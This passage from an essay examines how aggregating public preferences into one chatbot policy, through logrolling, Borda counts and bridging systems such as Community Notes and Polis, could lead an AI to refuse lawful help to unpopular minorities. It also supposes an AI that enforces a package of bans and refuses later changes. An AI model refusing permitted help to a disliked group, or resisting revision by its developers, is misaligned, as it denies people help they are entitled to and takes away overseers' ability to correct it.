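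OpenAI says it uses hard rules mainly to prevent catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaches of the law. If a legislature made it illegal to write leaflets for a certain group, a model that followed these rules would therefore refuse to write them, whatever its user's settings. Such a ban once depended on printers to comply, and the model's refusals would now help enforce it too.

The person who adjusts an AI is also not always the person who uses it. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, the February 2025 version of the spec puts OpenAI's own rules above instructions from developers who build products on the model, and those instructions above the user's. A company could therefore give its staff an AI that refuses to help some group, and the staff could not change the setting.

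Separate AIs for separate communities could help local majorities oppress minorities, as Madison feared would happen in small republics. Eight companies or towns could each use their own AI against a local enemy, like the eight states in the earlier example. People can usually switch chatbots more easily than they can move to another state, but an employee or a schoolchild may have no choice of AI.

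Developers can also separate decisions within a single AI. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends collecting ratings of different qualities through separate procedures, each with its own raters and instructions. People's views on a group's politics would then be less likely to affect ratings of a reply's accuracy or writing quality. The paper leaves open how much each rating should count when they conflict. A developer who trains one model on all the ratings still has to choose those weights, which recombines the separate decisions.

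## Trading support when one objective covers every policy

Combining several kinds of rating in one model makes the third assumption, that people decide on each ban separately, less likely to hold. If they don't, factions that would lose every separate vote can get their bans passed by supporting each other's.

### One hundred farmers and their roads

The standard account of logrolling comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), in their chapter *Simple Majority Voting*. They imagine a township of 100 farmers in which four or five depend on each local road. Any farmer can propose a repair, a majority decides, and all 100 share the cost through a property tax. If the farmers vote on each repair separately, they reject every one, because at least 95 of them would pay for a road they don't use.

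A farmer can get his road repaired by promising to vote for work on other farmers' roads if they vote for work on his, as long as at least 51 people join the bargain. But other farmers make bargains without him, and he has to help pay for those repairs too. Since everyone counts only the cost of the bargains they joined, the township spends more on its roads than the farmers would think worthwhile. A public that traded support for bans this way could end up with more bans than any faction wanted.

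No group of 51 farmers can rely on staying together. The 49 left out can offer two of its members excellent roads to switch sides, and the new majority is just as easy to break up.

These trades work only where people can see how others vote, such as in a legislature. In a referendum with a secret ballot, nobody can check whether a promise was kept. But Buchanan and Tullock also describe "implicit logrolling", in which a party puts together a programme that attracts people who each care about one item and may oppose all the others. Voters don't have to promise each other anything, because the party has already combined the items.

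### Three bans in one package

In the three-faction example, a ban gives 5 points to each member of the faction that favors it and takes 1 point from everyone else, so it loses 70 to 30 when voted on alone. The table shows the points each person gets from four possible packages.

| Package | Faction A | Faction B | Faction C | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's ban | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
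| A's and B's bans | 4 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| All three bans | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

In a vote between all three bans and none, the bans win 90 to 10, since every faction member nets 5 − 2 = 3 points. But a proposal to drop C's ban would then pass 70 to 30, because A, B and the other ten all gain from it. Proposals to drop B's ban and then A's would pass by the same margin. With no bans left, a proposal to bring back all three would win again.

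If a legislature kept repeating this cycle, spent equal time at each stage and varied which ban it dropped first, each group would be under a ban half the time. That is a poor kind of freedom, though better than a permanent ban. The package might also never pass, because Faction C has little reason to vote for it if it expects the others to drop C's preferred ban the following week.

Scattered dislikes also make the trade less worthwhile. In the example of the thousand voters, a majority needs six of the eight camps. With the same points as above, each member of a six-camp coalition would gain 5 from one ban and lose a total of 5 from the other five, and so would have no reason to join. Members of a five-camp coalition would each come out a point ahead, but they have only 500 votes, which is not a majority.

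This protection disappears if people hardly mind the other bans, and Gibson's 2005 survey suggests that many would welcome some of them.

### Trades and cycles

The cycle does not depend on these particular numbers. In *On division of the question*, the statistician Joseph Kadane (1972) assumed that preferences are separable, meaning that whether a person wants one ban does not depend on which others pass. He proved that if any package beats all the others, it is the one voters would choose issue by issue.

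The main idea of the proof is to change one policy at a time. If a package includes a ban most people oppose, removing only that ban produces a package that most people prefer, so the original loses a majority vote. The same argument applies to a package that leaves out something most people want, so only the issue-by-issue package can be unbeaten.

In the example that package is "no bans", which loses to all three bans together. So no package beats all the others, and majority preferences must form a cycle. In general, a cycle exists whenever a majority prefers a traded package to the result of separate votes. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, made the stronger argument that vote trading and cyclical majorities require the same preferences.

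That claim is too strong if it covers private deals among a few voters. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey 2018) describes a committee of five in which passing all three proposals would beat every other outcome in a majority vote. Two members can still gain by swapping votes, and after further swaps only one proposal passes, even though there was no cycle to begin with and a majority preferred the original result. A minority that most legislators would protect could lose its protection in the same way.

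### Deals that leave everyone worse off

Logrolling appeals to people because it lets them give up something they care little about to get something they care about a lot. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, accepted that this helps the traders but pointed out that it can harm everyone else. They thought occasional trading was probably good for society, but if everyone trades, everyone can end up worse off.

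Suppose a legislature has three equal factions, and any two can agree to pass two bans, one chosen by each. Each partner gains 3 points from its own ban and loses 1 from the other's. The third faction sympathises with both target groups and loses 3 points from each ban. Either ban would fail alone, because only one faction wants it. Under the deal, both pass, so each partner gains 2 points and the third faction loses 6.

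All three pairs have the same opportunity. After three deals, each faction has gained 4 points and lost 6, and six groups are under bans. No pair can avoid a net loss by refusing its own deal, because each partner would give up 2 points and still suffer from the bans the other pairs agreed to.

Uslaner and Davis (1975) argue in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, an article with the same main title, that requiring unanimous consent does not remove the paradox. Casella and Palfrey are more optimistic, because if a coalition of any size can form, including one of all the voters, trading cannot end at a result that everyone would like to replace. The three factions would therefore agree to cancel all six bans. This helps when every faction is suffering, but it does not help a target group whose losses no faction shares.

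### A rule that has to pick one package

A legislature can keep switching between packages of policies, but some procedures have to settle on one. One such procedure is the Borda count, which a reward model ends up following when it is trained on pooled comparisons. The three-faction example has eight possible packages, and each person gives a package one point for every package they like less and half a point for each other package they like equally.

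A member of Faction A likes A's ban alone best, then A's ban with one other, then all three bans, then no bans. Enacting all three therefore gets 4 points from each of the 90 faction members and 0 from each of the other ten, while "no bans" gets 3 points from each faction member and 7 from each of the ten.

| Package | Borda total |
|---|---|
| All three bans | 360 |
| Any one or two bans | 350 |
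| No bans | 340 |

So the Borda count picks all three bans, though each would lose a separate vote by 40 points. Cycling majorities would have dropped the bans one by one, but the Borda count chooses only once.

The result is fragile, because "no bans" comes first if 15 people in 100 oppose every ban instead of ten and the three factions shrink equally. With 29 firm opponents, about the share Gibson's survey suggests, "no bans" wins the Borda count easily, but a vote between all three bans and none would still go 71 to 29 for the bans. A choice between two packages is therefore more dangerous here than a Borda count over all eight.

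Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, propose using voting rules of this kind to choose an AI's whole policy, its rule for acting in every situation. They argue that adding up people's rewards has a serious flaw, because doubling the numbers in one person's reward function can change the result even though that person wants the same things. Rankings avoid this problem.

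Two of the other rules they adapt give opposite answers when applied to the eight packages:

- The proportional veto core lets any share of the people veto the same share of the options. It rules out "no bans", because 90% of people prefer one of the eight packages (12.5% of them) to it, and a group that size can block an option if it agrees on as little as 10% that it likes better. The ten opponents are too few to veto all three bans.
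- Maximum quantile fairness looks at whoever ranks a policy lowest and makes that rank as high as possible. It picks "no bans", which everyone likes at least as much as half of the packages. Every other package leaves somebody worse placed.

Choosing between whole packages therefore doesn't have to endanger minorities. A rule that prioritizes the worst-off person protects them here, but a rule that gives every group a veto in proportion to its size does not, even though it sounds equally fair.

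### What an AI would add

Buchanan and Tullock considered whether the farmers could replace bargaining with a formula for deciding when to repair a road. They thought this might work for closely related decisions, but they could not imagine one formula that weighed irrigation, farm payments, aid to Israel and the dredging of Baltimore's harbour. A model trained to score every answer is an attempt at something like that formula.

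Having one formula is still not enough to create a trade. In ordinary training the overall objective is an average of scores for separate answers:

Overall score = average over requests of r(request, answer)

If nothing links the requests, the AI gets the highest average score by giving the best-scoring answer to each one. Refusing to help B's target does not make an answer about A's target more attractive. Raters also usually compare two answers to one request, which is much closer to separate votes than to a vote on a package.

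Decisions about different groups could also become linked without anyone trading support. A model that learns to refuse one group might refuse similar groups as well. Or a developer could ask people to choose between two finished versions of a chatbot, each with a policy on every group. If one version restricted all three groups and the other restricted none, the three factions would prefer the first, and it would win 90 to 10. Staff who approve a complete set of written principles face the same kind of choice.

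Comparing every possible package would be much harder, because 30 separate restrictions can be combined in more than a billion ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the difficulty of computing the best policy among their objections to aggregating preferences. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this difficulty by estimating what fraction of all policies a person likes less than a given one, but they have tried this only in a small simulation. In it, an AI guarded five warehouses and could check only one at a time, and simulated people disagreed about which warehouses mattered. Adding up rewards produced a policy that almost ignored one person. The Borda count often does well when nobody wants to harm anyone else, and here it treated people much more equally.

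Language models can also bargain over packages. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiations, the models vote to accept or reject a complete deal after reading instructions that suggest weighing its total value to them. Their behaviour follows from this setup, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot trained on public preferences makes similar trades internally.

### Could an AI make the trade binding?

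More troublingly, an AI could hold the factions to their deal. In a legislature, losers can tempt some of the winners away from the majority. In *Dividing the Rulers*, Yuhui Li argues that this is where minorities get their bargaining power, and that institutions that stabilise majorities, rather than majority rule itself, are to blame for the suppression of minorities. An AI that enforced a package of bans would be such an institution.

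*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that advanced AI might enforce an agreement even against the interests of the party that built it. The essay discusses deals such as one between the United States and China to share future resources, with the hope of making the future more pluralistic. But a system that could stop a great power from breaking a treaty could presumably also stop Faction A from dropping C's ban. The essay says such mechanisms would be relatively untested. It also suggests giving agreements an expiry date, which would let the factions fall out again.

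Some theory supports the idea that trading eventually stops when trades are binding. Casella and Palfrey treat votes as ballots that people physically hand over, so nobody can break a promise. They prove that there is always some sequence of trades that leads to a point where no group wants to trade again. If every beneficial trade has some chance of happening, trading is certain to stop eventually. Traders can still pass on votes they have received, so their commitment is weaker than that of an AI that refuses all later changes.

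Current chatbots are far from this, because developers can retrain them and revise their written principles. Changing one rule at a time should help minorities. Kadane also proved that if every amendment must address a single issue, successful amendments can lead from any package to the issue-by-issue result, which no further amendment can defeat. If all three bans were in place, majorities would drop them one at a time until none remained. But the 90 people who prefer the full package would want to suspend the single-issue requirement, so it protects minorities only if those 90 can't suspend it. And at an AI company, staff make the amendments, not a public majority.

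The steps of the argument differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| One AI applies the same policy to many groups | observed in deployed chatbots |
| Language models vote on whole deals | observed, when researchers tell them to |
| A voting rule picks an AI's whole policy | theory and a small simulation |
| The chosen package bans groups that separate votes would protect | theory, with invented preferences |
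| An AI makes the trade binding | proposal |

### Minorities can trade too

Logrolling favours the group that cares most about an issue, which is often the group under threat. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. It might pass in a national referendum, because the voters mildly in favour would outnumber those strongly opposed. They argue that it would have no chance in Congress, because the minority's supporters would promise their votes on other matters to anyone who helped defeat it.

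Voting on policies separately can even be more dangerous than voting on them together. Kadane gives an example with three voters and three proposals, each of which takes a dollar from one voter and gives thirty cents to each of the others. Every proposal passes, two to one, and all three voters end up forty cents poorer. The same can happen to three equally large groups that mildly dislike each other. If they vote on one ban at a time, all three groups are silenced. If they vote once on the whole package, they reject it, because each group cares more about its own freedom than about silencing the other two.

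Referendums on state constitutions offer some evidence that combining proposals into one package can unite their opponents. Kadane collected the results of votes on constitutional revisions in nine American states from 1967 to 1969. Five states put all their revisions into one package, and voters rejected all five packages. The other four split their revisions into 37 parts, of which 35 passed. His explanation is that most voters wanted reform but a few strongly opposed each particular change, and a single package let all those opponents vote together. Nine states are a small sample, and the states that split their revisions may have proposed less controversial ones. Still, a package that threatened many groups at once could provoke the same alliance.

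Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a friendlier use of trade, in which people with different moral views each give up what matters less to them. For example, someone who cares about recycling might agree to stop littering if someone who hates litter starts to recycle. Two hostile factions could similarly agree to leave each other's allies alone.

All these remedies work only for groups that have something to offer. Southern Democrats held many seats in Congress, whereas American Communists in 1954 had almost no votes to trade. In the three-faction example, suppose two of the ten people outside the factions belong to the group C wants to ban. They can help A and B remove C's ban by 70 votes to 30, but only by voting for a package that still bans the other two groups.

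Party programmes already bundle policies, and a party in power can enforce its bargain for years. The next election limits this, because the factions left out of the bargain can then offer the party's supporters a better deal. An AI would add a new danger only if it kept the bargain in force after enough people had changed sides to defeat it.

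## Bridging as a replacement for scattered dislikes (2021–2026)

Scattered dislikes protect minorities only by accident, so a developer who pools everyone's preferences into one AI could remove that protection without meaning to. A deliberate substitute would be to adopt a restriction only if people who usually disagree with each other support it. This applies bridging, which ranks proposals by such support instead of by total support.

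In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe the goal of bridging as more mutual understanding and trust across divides. They recommend looking for "diverse approval", support from people normally on opposite sides, and stress that this differs from majority approval. Most existing systems use bridging to choose what people see, not to decide whom an AI should refuse to help, so applying them to restrictions takes some extrapolation.

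### Community Notes

The largest bridging system is Community Notes on X, which began in January 2021 as Twitter's Birdwatch. Users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula that predicts each rating:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
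- i_u is how lenient this particular rater is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is after allowing for everyone's viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

Nobody tells the program who is left-wing or right-wing. It works out the positions from the ratings, in four steps:

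1. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and drops notes and raters with very few ratings.
2. It finds the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times heavier on μ, i_u and i_n than on the positions, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can.
3. It labels the notes provisionally, drops raters who disagreed with too many of the labels, and repeats the calculation.
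4. It publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.5, no rater is unusually lenient, and every rater is at either +1 or −1. All 95 raters at +1 call a note helpful, and all five at −1 call it unhelpful. Without the penalties, an f_n of 0.5 and an i_n of 0 fit these ratings exactly, so the note stays hidden despite 95% support. If 90% of raters on each side call a second note helpful, its i_n is 0.40 and the program publishes it.

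X now applies this method to about three million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). Meta, TikTok and Bluesky have been experimenting with similar systems.

### Polis and Remesh

Polis, an online consultation tool, sorts people into separate groups instead of placing them on a line. Participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and can add statements of their own. The program groups people who vote alike, then estimates each group's agreement with each statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula:

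Estimated agreement = (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together. If everyone in two groups of 30 supports a statement and everyone in a third group of 30 opposes it, the score is 31/32 × 31/32 × 1/32, or about 0.03. A statement supported by 18 of the 30 members in each group scores about 0.21, even though it has 54 supporters in total and the first statement has 60.

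*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares Polis with Remesh, a similar platform that scores a statement by its approval in the least favourable group. The two rules can rank statements differently. Suppose one group contains 70% of the public and another 30%, and two statements each have 60% support overall. The first has 60% support in both groups. The second has the support of everyone in the smaller group but only three sevenths of the larger one. Remesh ranks the first statement higher, whereas Polis ranks the second higher (0.43 against 0.36), even though most of the larger group rejects it.

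Organisers who use Remesh usually choose in advance which groups to compare. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, where the relevant groups were obvious from the start.

### Trials with AI systems

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write principles for a chatbot, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. According to Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), the participants were a representative sample of roughly a thousand American adults.

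Polis found two opinion groups, and the organisers built the principles from statements with support in both. Anthropic trained one model on these principles and another on principles its own staff had written. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model on nine social dimensions and did about as well at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

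That is mildly encouraging, since a chatbot that refuses less is less likely to shut out an unpopular group. But the bias tests measured stereotypes in the model's answers, not whether it would refuse to help a disliked organisation with its leaflets. A 2% minority would also have had only about 20 people in the sample, too few to have much influence in either of two large groups.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed to write statements that a small group can endorse. Each person writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses a voting rule to select one. People then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

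In 2024 the developers published trials with 5,734 participants. People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together after the discussion. The successful statements included dissenters' views while respecting the majority's position.

But a statement can acknowledge dissenters without giving them any power to stop a decision. Many minorities would also have no member in the group, because a random group of five has only about a one in ten chance of including someone from a 2% minority. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position* that AI summaries of larger discussions often under-represent minority views too, and they want AI to support public deliberation without making the decisions.

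Leibo and colleagues have a more basic objection. They associate the Habermas Machine with the idea that disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding, and they doubt that societies work that way. A faction may understand a group perfectly well and still want to silence it, and better wording will not help then.

### The three factions under bridging

In the three-faction example, any single ban has one faction behind it and two against it, while a package of all three has every faction behind it. The Polis scores depend on whether the program treats the ten people who oppose every ban as a group or spreads them among the factions:

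| Proposal | Opponents spread among the factions | Opponents in a group of their own |
|---|---|---|
| One ban | 0.0007 | 0.00008 |
| All three bans together | 0.68 | 0.08 |

Bridging therefore stops the single bans easily but does not reliably stop the package. The Community Notes formula has the same weakness. If the ten opponents are spread along the line, the package has 90% support on both sides, like the second note in the earlier example, and it passes.

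Developers could avoid this by scoring each restriction separately, or by treating the people it targets as a group whose consent is necessary. The second remedy works badly for very small groups under the ordinary Polis formula. If a target group has two members and both vote no, its estimated agreement is (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 0.25. For a group of thirty who all vote no, the estimate is 0.03. The added 1 and 2 prevent hasty conclusions from a few votes, but they also weaken a very small group's objection.

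A developer could instead give each target group a veto. But then somebody would have to decide who belongs to the group and what it may veto, since few people would let an armed group block a rule against helping with kidnappings.

### Groups too small to count

Polis can report only two to five groups, which Gelauff identifies as one of the main ways its design limits the results. So it could not show all eight camps among the thousand voters, let alone the smaller groups they wanted to ban.

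More participants would not necessarily help. The largest of the 119 conversations Gelauff studied, run by the left-wing German movement Aufstehen, had 33,547 participants. A 2% minority there would have had about 670 members, and the program could still have absorbed them into a larger group.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, warn that searching for consensus can erase minority voices. They tested an alternative called justified representation. It requires that when organisers choose *k* opinions to represent *n* people, every group of at least *n* ÷ *k* people who share an opinion must include someone who approves of at least one chosen opinion.

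This guarantee covers only groups above a minimum size. A list of five opinions protects groups of 20% or more, but a 2% group needs a list of 50. Even then, the group gets only an opinion on the list, which is much weaker than a veto over a ban.

### Which divide the program finds

Blair and colleagues tested the Polis method on approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election. The method ranked François Bayrou, a centrist whom 47% of voters in the data approved of, 11th out of 12 candidates, because it happened to divide the voters in a way that made his support look narrow.

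They solve this by averaging over many divisions. For each statement, they split people into those who approve of it and those who do not, and measure how well a second statement does in both groups. Bayrou came first on two measures of this kind.

This makes the result depend less on one arbitrary grouping, but it does little for very small groups. One of the measures multiplies each split's contribution by 4*w*(1 − *w*), where *w* is the share of people on one side, so an even split has a weight of 1 and a split that separates 2% of people from the rest has a weight of about 0.08.

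Community Notes assumes that its raters are split along a single divide. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted its basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found at least two divides. One was roughly left against right, and the other seemed to be about trust in institutions such as public health agencies. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also split raters little along the second divide, but only 11.7% of those that split them most.

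Adding the missing dimension would not have got these notes published under the current rule, because they also had a low i_n in the two-dimensional model. The result suggests that a large group of opponents can block a proposal even when the program does not model what they disagree about, but a 2% minority is too small to do this.

Andreou and Sirivianos leave open what a two-dimensional rule should require. Requiring agreement across both divides would stop more restrictions than the present rule does, and accepting agreement across either one would stop fewer.

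### When the minority stops objecting

Bridging also depends on people in the smaller camp saying what they think. In September 2022 Community Notes began to base contributors' right to write notes on how often their ratings matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

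They interpret this as strategic conformity, in which minority raters vote for what they expect to win. Twitter also changed owners in October 2022, so the new rule may not explain the whole shift. Longer-standing raters moved further than newcomers, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

A bridging rule for restrictions would be much weaker with this kind of incentive. If members of the smaller camp lost their vote for opposing too many restrictions that later passed, some would start supporting restrictions they dislike, and the program would record their support as agreement between the camps.

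### Dislikes that cross the divide

A restriction that people on both sides sincerely support is a harder problem, because the program is then working as its designers intended. Ovadya and Thorburn's example is a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, shared by some people on the left and some on the right. Such a prejudice is a bridge between the two sides, and Ovadya and Thorburn suggest that designers may need extra constraints to exclude it.

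If 80% of each of two large parties want to silence the same small group, the minimum rule gives the ban a score of 0.8. A ban that 95% of one party and 5% of the other want scores only 0.05. Bridging therefore stops the partisan ban but ranks the shared one near the top. It would probably have done little to protect American Communists in 1954, when hostility to them was widespread. Racist groups could be in a similar position now, since they are the most common target in both parties.

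Factions that dislike different groups might all support a vague rule against "dangerous extremists", each with its own enemy in mind. If vagueness generally attracted support in this way, vague statements should get high bridging scores. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) offers some reassurance, finding that vaguer statements in four Polis datasets were no better at winning support from both sides. However, the datasets were not about banning groups, and a politician who deliberately wrote an ambiguous ban might win broader support than ordinary participants did.

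### Protections can fail too

A high bar for change favours whatever rule is already in place. Suppose the AI already refuses to help the group that Faction C dislikes, and someone proposes ending the refusal. Factions A and B and the ten opponents of all bans support the proposal, so it would win a majority vote by 70 to 30. But Faction C unanimously opposes it, so its Polis score is only about 0.03 and bridging keeps the refusal in place.

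The default matters more for an AI than for a legislature. If a legislature passes no law against a group, the group remains free to speak. But an AI has to either help with or refuse each request, so the developer has to choose which response is the default. If it is refusal, an unpopular group needs support from opposing sides just to get ordinary help.

In Community Notes, the starting point can strongly affect a note's score. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that the system's penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to each new note. If real ratings average 0.6 above what the rest of the formula predicts, a note needs about 18 of them to reach the threshold of 0.40.

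In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X had published 10.85% of notes overall, including 27.2% of those about scams, but 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Not all the unpublished notes deserved to appear, but the bridging rule evidently leads to publication least often on some of the most divisive subjects. Such inaction would help a group facing a new restriction and hurt one seeking a new protection.

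Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge a broader version of this worry, that destructive conflict may sometimes drive social change. A movement that offends most people at first could struggle under any system that rewards broad approval.

### Rights and supermajorities

A supermajority rule also makes restrictions harder to adopt, but it counts votes the same way whichever side they come from. Birdwatch originally published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", and Wojcik and colleagues compared that rule with the bridging formula.

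In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by the supermajority rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, while those who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely. Bridging also improved the notes' helpfulness ratings by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

The comparison may make bridging look better than it is, because Twitter chose its algorithm using the same survey. In a new survey in April 2022, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by about 26%, but that survey did not retest the supermajority rule. Both surveys measured whether notes corrected misleading claims, and neither tested whether either rule protected unpopular people.

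Unlike both rules, a fixed right forbids some restrictions no matter how people vote. The table compares the three approaches, assuming that the right entitles every group to ordinary help with lawful speech.

| Proposal | 84% supermajority | Bridging | Fixed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faction's ban, with 30% support | fails | fails | fails |
| Three bans together, with 90% support | passes | passes unless the opponents count as a group | fails |
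| A ban with 95% support, all from one side | passes | fails | fails |
| A ban with 60% support on every side | fails | may pass | fails |
| Ending an existing refusal, with 70% support | fails | fails if one faction is opposed | the right already requires it |

Bridging protects a united minority better than a supermajority rule does, if the program recognises the minority as a side. It is worse than a supermajority rule at protecting a group that everyone moderately dislikes. Only a right protects a group regardless of its size or how many people dislike it.

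But someone has to define and enforce the right, and for an AI that is usually the company's staff. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) defends bridging algorithms partly on the grounds that they treat all viewpoints alike and can work at scale without a platform or government openly deciding which speech to favour.

That is an advantage over a moderator who decides case by case, but people still have discretion over how many groups the program may find, how high to set the threshold, and whether to put several restrictions in one proposal. Treating all viewpoints alike also gives no reason to reject a prejudice that people on every side share.

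Ovadya and Thorburn reply to critics that existing systems deserve the same scrutiny. Social media companies already rank posts by how much attention they attract, which can reward people for being divisive, and the companies seldom had to justify that choice in advance. Ovadya and Thorburn also do not regard bridging as a complete solution.

On that view, rights and bridging can coexist. A developer could guarantee every group help with lawful speech and use bridging for choices that don't affect that guarantee, such as which context to add to a disputed claim. Protection for unpopular groups would then depend on the guarantee and on how hard it is for the developer to withdraw it.
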